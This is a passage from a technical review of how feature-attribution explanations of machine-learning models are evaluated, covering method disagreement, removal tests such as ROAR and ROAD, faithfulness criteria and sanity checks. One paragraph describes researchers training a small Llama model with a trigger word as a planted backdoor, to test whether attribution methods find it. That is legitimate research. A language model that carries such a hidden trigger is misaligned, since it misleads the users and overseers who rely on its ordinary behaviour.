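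Later studies have found similar disagreements. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but ranked only 20 of the 28 pairs of those features in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.43). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that LIME and two versions of SHAP sometimes differ even on whether a feature raises or lowers the model's output.

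*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a practical indicator of robustness, but methods can agree and still be wrong. For the flagged payment, gradients and LRP both give the two signs a score of zero. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This changes the model, so it cannot show which method was right about the original one.

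Equally accurate models can also have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from disagreement between methods. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when equally good models rank them differently.

### An impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods

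An attribution can also fail to show how the model behaves near the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, which can be an average over many inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

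The theorem concerns a user who wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows as one feature varies within a chosen distance of its present value. For example, the output might rise or fall with income. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond that distance on both sides, and the baseline has some probability of falling there.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviours.

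Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of recognising the first and the second behaviour. A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, does equally well.

Two models with one feature can receive the same attribution even though they respond in opposite directions to a change in that feature. Suppose one model outputs x/2, and the other outputs 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But raising x from 2 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

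The theorem does not directly cover any of the four methods. Bilodeau and colleagues state that gradients and LIME are not complete and linear, although LIME becomes so when it uses KernelSHAP's weights. They do not discuss LRP or BETA. LRP's basic rule is not complete in general, since it gives the two warning signs a total of 0 when the output has risen by 1. It is complete for ReLU networks without biases if the baseline is zero, but those networks are not rich enough for the theorem to apply. BETA does not produce attributions. The theorem concerns what an attribution reveals about a model. Two methods that it covers could agree perfectly, so it does not show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, which is what Sarpong and Commey cite it for.

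Because the guarantee is about the worst case, attributions might still work on ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

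Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough distance of the input, but that distance depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but that explanations become informative if the user knows the model is simple or robust.

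Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what to ask about a model and then querying it directly. If the model has ten features and its output cannot change too quickly, about 20,000 queries would detect an output change of more than 1% in over 90% of cases, with no false alarms.

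## Testing explanations by removing features

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents a model's behaviour, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by the blue sky around them, a heatmap that highlights only the aeroplane is plausible but not faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to keep such criteria separate when evaluating explanations, and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. BETA's rules, for example, would fail such a standard because they do not always match the black box.

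Reading an explanation shows only whether it is plausible. To test whether it is faithful to the model, researchers usually change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies.

### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues tested LRP this way on handwritten digits. They ranked each digit's pixels by relevance and inverted them one after another, rerunning the network as they went. The score for the correct digit fell sharply when they started with the most relevant pixels, but only slowly when they started with pixels with relevance near zero.

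Bach and colleagues chose not to grade heatmaps by how well they matched the outline of the digit. LRP had given high relevance to some blank areas, such as the gap at the top of a 4. When they inverted only the most relevant background pixels, the score for the correct digit still fell quickly, so the network relied on those areas. They also computed relevances for a wrong digit and inverted the pixels that counted against it. Partway through, the network read 3s as 8s, but when they tried to turn 4s into 9s, the 4s became a noisy blob on a stick and the score for "9" rose only moderately. They acknowledged that digits mildly favour their method, because networks learn them well and may use the same shapes as people do.

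Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs and used it to compare methods. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colours, most relevant first. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = average over all images of [1/(L + 1) × Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))],

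where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 6, 4 and 3 as three squares disappear. The falls from the original score are 0, 4, 6 and 7, so the AOPC is 17/4, or 4.25. If another heatmap ranks the same squares differently and the score falls to 9, 7 and 3, the AOPC is 2.75. The measure uses only the order of the squares, so it can't detect an explanation that exaggerates how much the top square matters.

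Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of the image, in 5,040 photographs from each of three collections. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. Deconvolution, which sends a signal backwards through the network's filters, came second. Gradient-based sensitivity maps came last, and on one collection, SUN397, they did worse than replacing squares in a random order. The network was trained on a different collection, and the researchers suggest that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar photographs.

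All five researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper, but their test doesn't depend on conservation. They acknowledged that a gradient measures something different from their test, which replaces whole squares with arbitrary colours. In a further experiment, AOPC rose with the network's accuracy during training, so a method's score on one network is a poor guide to its score on another.

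Pixel flipping remains a standard test, and the comparison of AttnLRP with other methods used a version of it.

### Missing information or a strange picture?

Covering parts of a photograph with squares of random colour makes it unlike the images the model was trained on. The model's score may therefore fall even if the squares covered nothing important.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

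Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network after every removal. It computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a network from scratch on the result. The better the attribution method was at finding informative pixels, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets, half of them for a variant that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each. The table shows accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds and of food. The last three methods in the table combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image.

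| How the pixels were ranked | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| At random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| SmoothGrad (average of the slopes) | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (average of the squared slopes) | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad (variance of the slopes) | 9.2% | 15.7% |

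Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the new networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. This is partly because a ranking by signed slopes puts pixels with strongly negative slopes last, although they may matter just as much as those with strongly positive ones. But squaring alone made the plain methods only slightly better than random, so squaring does not explain the large gains by itself.

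### What retraining measures

An important drawback of ROAR is that it scores different networks from the one the explanations describe. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features, whereas AOPC measures a particular model.

Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model uses only x₁. A faithful explanation therefore attributes the model's decisions to x₁. After ROAR removes x₁, the retrained model learns to use x₂ and is just as accurate, so the faithful explanation gets the worst possible score. To address this problem, Hooker and colleagues recommended removing features in several stages, since accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy is removed. They also warned against using ROAR for simple models that ignore some of their inputs, unless the user recomputes the explanations after each retraining.

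Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data raises the same difficulty. They generated 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important. Removing those 12 without retraining quickly reduced the model's performance, while ROAR showed no loss until the informative features began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues took this as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use uninformative features to cancel the noise in informative ones. For example, if x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. The original model probably relied on the 12 features, so the test without retraining may have measured its reliance on them correctly.

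### Filling in the gaps

ROAR can also misjudge an explanation if every removed pixel gets the same colour, because the new network can detect which pixels are missing, and their arrangement may identify the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR removes it. The new network can still get the answer from which side has the missing pixels. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

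To see how much this matters, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the removal masks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The masks show which pixels were removed but contain no colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the complete photographs.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the exact averages.

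Attribution methods can be tested by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. When a single colour replaced the removed pixels and the model was retrained, the two orders gave almost uncorrelated rankings of eight methods (rank correlation −0.01). ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients had been the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other, but it was the best in both with the new filling. The visible masks may therefore largely explain its poor results in ROAR.

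ROAD's filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds without retraining, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. Skipping retraining also means the test evaluates the original network again.

The two orders still disagreed somewhat. Rong and colleagues suggest that this may be legitimate, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding the most relevant ones. Agreement between the orders is also only indirect evidence, because two tests with the same bias would also agree.

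### Better scores from blurring

These tests do favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results level with those of the leading methods. Song, Cha and Seo tested the effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest revision 2026). They blurred the maps from several attribution methods and some baselines, and compared the results before and after on three image collections. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Many of the gains were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

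Blurring a map uses only the map, not the network or the image. It therefore cannot add information about the network, according to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence of a more informative map.

They also give an artificial example in which the score improves although the explanation loses all information about the model. Suppose the correct label always equals x₁, while x₂ is random. One method selects whichever feature the model uses, and another always selects x₁, regardless of the model. ROAR gives the second a better score, because removing x₁ always destroys the information about the label.

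The bias probably arises because a solid block hides more than scattered pixels do. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph and retrained the networks, which reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. ROAD probably shares the bias because it can restore an isolated pixel from its neighbours but not the middle of a large hole. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did best in ROAR, but some of their advantage may come only from the shape of the regions they removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image.

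### Three criteria and one flagged payment

Other tests define faithfulness by a formula. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three of the best known. In each formula, s is the model's score for the output being explained.

Infidelity applies to attributions. It measures how well an attribution φ predicts the effect of changing the input x by a random amount I:

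infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])².

The term φ·I is the change that the attribution predicts, which is the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. Lower values are better.

The other two criteria apply to a reason R, meaning a set of features that an explanation singles out:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

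A good explanation should have low sufficiency, despite the measure's name, because the features it identifies should preserve the model's score on their own. It should also have high comprehensiveness, because removing everything the model relied on should lower the score.

The fraud model from the previous section outputs 1 if a payment comes from a new device, from a foreign country or both, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the two criteria for reasons apply to a payment that comes from both a new device and a foreign country.

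| Reason | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| New device | 0 | 0 |
| New device and foreign country | 0 | 1 |

"New device" is perfectly sufficient, since the model would flag the payment for that alone. But its comprehensiveness is zero, the same as for an empty explanation, because the foreign country keeps the output at 1 when "new device" is removed. Naming both signs does well on both criteria, which is impossible for an explanation limited to one sign.

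For the same payment, a gradient assigns the two signs (0, 0) and SHAP assigns them (½, ½). Either attribution can score better on infidelity.

| Signs removed | Fall in the output | Squared error of (0, 0) | Squared error of (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explanation (0, 0) has lower infidelity than (½, ½) if the test removes both signs in fewer than a fifth of the trials, and higher infidelity if it does so more often. If the test removes the device alone, the country alone and both together equally often, (⅓, ⅓) has lower infidelity than either, although it is not exactly right for any of the three removals. Pixel flipping can't separate the explanations, because the output stays at 1 after the first removal and drops to 0 after the second, whichever sign goes first. Every ranking therefore has an AOPC of ⅓.

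Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example model has four yes-or-no features and gives the input being explained a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Each attribution in the table is best on one criterion when its two highest-ranked features are taken as the reason.

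| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Here infidelity removes one feature at a time, so the attribution that lists how much the model's score falls when each of the four features is removed alone gets a perfect result. But the two features it ranks highest give a score of only 1 out of 20 on their own. The model is not especially odd, because adding a feature never lowers its score.

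### Measurements on tables and legal texts

The same disagreement appears with real data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared how LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation explain logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average value and measures the change in the output.

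They measured faithfulness in two ways. The Faithfulness Estimate, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether features with larger attributions also cause larger changes in the output. Selectivity is pixel flipping applied to the columns of tabular data. They also measured average sensitivity, or how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The table averages results over cases that all three models classified correctly. It covers the largest group of results, in which the models' F1 scores (a measure of classification quality) were between 70% and 75%.

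| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 | 0.170 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 | 1.110 |
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 | 0.134 |

Feature ablation did far better than the other two methods on the Faithfulness Estimate, and the three methods ranked in the same order in every other group of correctly classified cases. They were almost equal on selectivity, where their averages never differed by more than about 0.04 within any of these groups.

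Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation and the Faithfulness Estimate rely on similar changes to the input. Ablation measures the effect of changing a feature, and the Faithfulness Estimate then checks the result by changing features again. Ablation is therefore almost guaranteed a high score, even where it misses something important, as it can for the flagged payment.

LIME's settings may also have contributed to its low score. The researchers used only 200 samples per explanation, while the standard software for tabular data uses 5,000. One dataset had 1,776 features, far more than 200 samples can separate reliably. The researchers also used a kernel width of 0.1, although Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths.

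Changing the model can alter these scores too. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to identify alleged human-rights violations in court judgments. They then trained a second version with a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The two versions classified cases equally well, but the sufficiency of SHAP's explanations was worse for the second in all five training runs. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the stereotypes' content was not the cause. Sufficiency alone can't show whether SHAP's explanations became less faithful or the model became worse at classifying a few words without their context.

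### One requirement, completed in different ways

Shanklin and colleagues argue that criteria disagree because researchers share an incomplete general requirement and complete it in different ways. They also consider two alternatives, that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is or that they measure the same quantity with different errors.

They support this by rewriting eight criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. For example, comprehensiveness and AOPC both reward a fall in the score, but comprehensiveness removes one fixed set of features, while AOPC removes larger and larger sets and averages the falls. On this view, the eight criteria check different claims about the model against its outputs.

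A second argument, independent of the eight criteria, is that an accurate explanation must make an accurate claim, but a list of features doesn't specify a claim. "New device" could mean that the payment would have passed without the new device, which is false, or that the new device was enough to flag the payment, which is true. Similarly, the numbers in an attribution could predict the effect of changing each feature or merely rank the features.

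The first argument is weaker than it looks because the common form admits only criteria that judge a fixed model by its outputs, so the criteria unsurprisingly share this standard. The form excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test that examines a model's internal computation. The eight criteria therefore can't be used to refute the rival idea that a faithful explanation must describe that computation. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features. They also leave open whether some choices, such as the value that replaces a removed feature, are part of the requirement or part of how it is measured.

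They propose justifying a criterion by considering what the explanation is supposed to explain, which rules govern its content, and what purpose it serves. They apply these considerations to US credit-refusal notices, but the flagged payment also shows how the purpose can matter. A customer who can correct only one sign needs to know what that correction would achieve. Removing one sign at a time tests this, and it favours (0, 0) because correcting one sign achieves nothing. An analyst comparing the payment with one that has neither sign needs a test that removes both, which favours (½, ½). For an investigator who only wants to confirm that the bank had adequate grounds for the flag, sufficiency is the natural criterion, and "new device" meets it.

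These considerations don't always settle the matter. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, testing them one at a time credits the penalty to neither, as in the fraud model. Dividing the penalty between them avoids this, but in other cases it can rank a factor lower even though correcting that factor alone would remove the entire penalty. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such joint effects, but they ask evaluators to state which criterion they chose and why, so that others can challenge the choice.

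## Testing explanations against a known answer

Removal tests depend on choices such as what replaces a missing feature, and different criteria can favour different explanations. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by checking whether an explanation method finds the important features of a model when they already know what those features are. To know them in advance, they build the model themselves, choose one simple enough to read, or plant a feature that the model can hardly ignore.

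The known answer used to test an explanation has to be about the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's output. The two can differ if the model has learned something wrong. The mutagenicity study, for example, compared explanation vectors with textbook chemistry, which concerns the features that determine the label.

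### LIME on models that people can read

Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to sort book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. None of these models used more than ten words from any review, so the researchers could see which words mattered. LIME's explanations, which could list up to ten words, included on average more than 90% of the words that mattered. This measure, called recall, doesn't penalize explanations for including irrelevant words. If a tree used only four words, an explanation that named those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%.

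A gradient method compared with LIME had low recall. It took its gradients from Parzen-window approximations of the tested models, like those Baehrens and colleagues fitted to classifiers that output only labels, rather than from the models themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the approximations were poor because the classifiers had so many features. A logistic regression's own gradient would have found every relevant word in the review. But a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its own gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient method needs an approximation.

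In a second experiment, the researchers randomly marked 25% of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users then tried to identify such predictions from the explanations alone. LIME did best for all four types of model tested, but the comparison was uneven. Users of LIME or the Parzen method distrusted a prediction only if the surrogate's prediction changed when the marked features were removed. Users of the other two methods distrusted a prediction if its explanation contained even one marked feature. The random method chose ten features at random, which would include at least one marked feature about 94% of the time, so its users distrusted nearly every prediction.

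The third experiment tested whether explanations could help a user choose the better of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features, each of which appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it no longer helped distinguish them. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 on the test data. A simulated user saw explanations of a few validation reviews, marked any artificial features in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than a procedure that removed the most influential words one by one, and submodular pick improved LIME's results. The Parzen method was only slightly better than chance.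 The simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw, which real users often can't do.

### Does the trained model use the intended feature?

Researchers can't read the correct explanation directly from most black-box models, so they often control the data instead. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds are unrelated to the labels, so the paper counts any attribution to them as an error.

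This assumes that the trained model relies on the shape. *xaitimesynth* (2026), which introduces software for generating artificial time series, reports the usual defence that if only one feature carries information about the label and the model is accurate, the model probably uses that feature. But the model may use only part of the feature. A single corner is enough to tell a triangle from a circle, and a faithful map that highlighted only the corner would score lower for missing the rest of the triangle.

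When researchers add a feature to real data, a model can ignore it and use the original features. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore reassigns some of the labels. If a watermark on an X-ray matches the new labels and the medical features do not, a model can be accurate only by using the watermark. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) instead compares pairs of models trained so that a feature matters more to one than to the other. Some attribution methods were more likely than others to give high importance to features that mattered little.

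Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get the known answer from the trained model. They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated bird images. Researchers remove one part of a bird, such as the beak, and measure how much the model's output falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. For tabular data, the researchers lower one feature at a time by a small step, usually a hundredth of its range.

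The known answer then describes the model, but only one aspect of it. Suppose a model outputs 2x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0.1, 0.9). Lowering each feature by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.02 and 0.01 respectively, so the benchmark counts x₁ as twice as important. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero assign 0.2 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂, which correctly divides the output of 1.1. The benchmark would still give them a lower score because it measures slopes.

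### Networks built by hand

Researchers can know how a network works by setting its weights themselves. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write a separate test for each function of a program. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods, where 0 is perfect.

| Behaviour of the network | LIME | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
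|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.179 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| A feature matters when it is zero | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 |
| All conditions must be true | 0.064 | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| At least one condition must be true | 0.064 | 3.287 | 0.000 |

LIME handled interactions between inputs poorly, as it did with "not bad". Gradient times input failed badly when an input of zero mattered because, like LRP's basic rule, it assigns such an input no importance. Integrated gradients scored well partly because the researchers defined the right answer by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, and integrated gradients also compare an input with a baseline.

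Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. For "at least one condition must be true", the error of gradient times input fell from 3.287 on the hand-built network to 0.066 on the trained one, although the two networks' outputs were almost identical. Every input in this task was either −1 or 1, so the data did not determine the network's slopes between those values.

The hand-built networks also exposed a programming error in Captum, a popular software library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT should have ignored certain irrelevant features, but it had an average error of 62.9 because the library applied a normalisation step to the wrong output. Correcting this reduced the error to 0.

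For text, the researchers trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In a version that did this very reliably, the trigger received 37% of LIME's attribution and all of the attribution from feature ablation, which removes one word at a time. In a less reliable version, the trigger received 2% and 8%. These lower figures are hard to interpret because the methods may have missed the trigger, or the model may have depended on other words too.

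LIME's errors also grow as models become less linear. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) measured how well explanations predicted a network's response to small changes in artificial data. LIME's error was 0.00 when the data followed a linear formula, 0.43 for a smooth nonlinear formula and 3.20 for one with sudden steps. Random explanations had errors of 5.98, 6.00 and 8.81 for the same three formulas.

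### Scrambling the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs no list of important features. Researchers replace the network's weights, which contain everything it has learned, with random numbers. If the saliency map barely changes, it reveals little about what the network learned.

The researchers scrambled an image network layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU unit on the way back, gave almost the same map even when every layer was random, as did a combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that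 uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers, but the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately. The rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero with signs included and stayed much higher without them. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. If their slopes are 3, −2, 1 and −4, the products are 0, 0, 1 and −4. With random new slopes of −1, 5, −2 and 3, they are 0, 0, −2 and 3. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, whatever the network has learned. LRP was not part of the experiment, but its basic rule has the same problem in ReLU networks.

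In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so a person looking at its map might have thought the network had learned to recognise the digit.

### Objections to the scrambling test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) agree that an explanation should change when the model's weights change, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Most of these researchers had also worked on the original LRP paper, and LRP does poorly in such rankings.

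Their first objection is that noise gets the best score. The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how their pixel values vary together, so it finds almost no similarity between two maps of random noise. A method can therefore improve its score by adding noise to its maps. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are already noisy, which may partly explain why they score so well.

The second objection is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after the scrambling. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one activation is five times as large as another and both get random weights from the same bell curve, the smaller one contributes more only about 13% of the time. Some networks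 have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers in such a network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-ranked parts of photographs and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients on this test. The result is not conclusive, because removal tests can favour maps with solid regions. Binder and colleagues recommend using the scrambling test only to decide whether a map responds to the model's weights.

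The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random networks. Guided backpropagation's failure in the original test therefore does not rule it out for every task.

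### A source tag on horse photographs

Explanations sometimes reveal a shortcut that researchers did not plant. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named this problem after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. They used LRP to compare two classifiers, a neural network and an older type, trained on photographs from the Pascal VOC contest. The older classifier had an average precision of 80.45% on horses, almost as high as the neural network's 81.60%.

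The neural network's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders. The older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. The researchers checked this explanation by editing the images. When they removed the tag from a photograph the older classifier had classified correctly, it no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier detected a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone, because they show what the model does with and without the tag.

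The neural network also used a shortcut. Its input had to be square, so the software filled the edges of non-square photographs by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network learned to use them. The LRP heatmaps showed this, but the researchers had looked through them for all 20 classes without noticing. They found the problem only with SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group. Changing how the software filled the edges then strongly affected the network's output.

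### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to measure how often explanations reveal them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every training image of one class. To confirm that the models had learned the shortcut, they added it to other images. They counted a model as dependent on the shortcut if this changed the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of the images, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

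The table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A value of 1 means the two were identical.

| Method | Hands, model uses tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
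| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model used it, but they often highlighted it almost as much when the model ignored it. For dog images, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it than when the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at images without one, where an attribution can't highlight it. For hand images without a tag, the gradient maps of tag-dependent and normal models had a similarity of only 0.37. A user would normally miss this possible warning sign because they have no second model to compare with.

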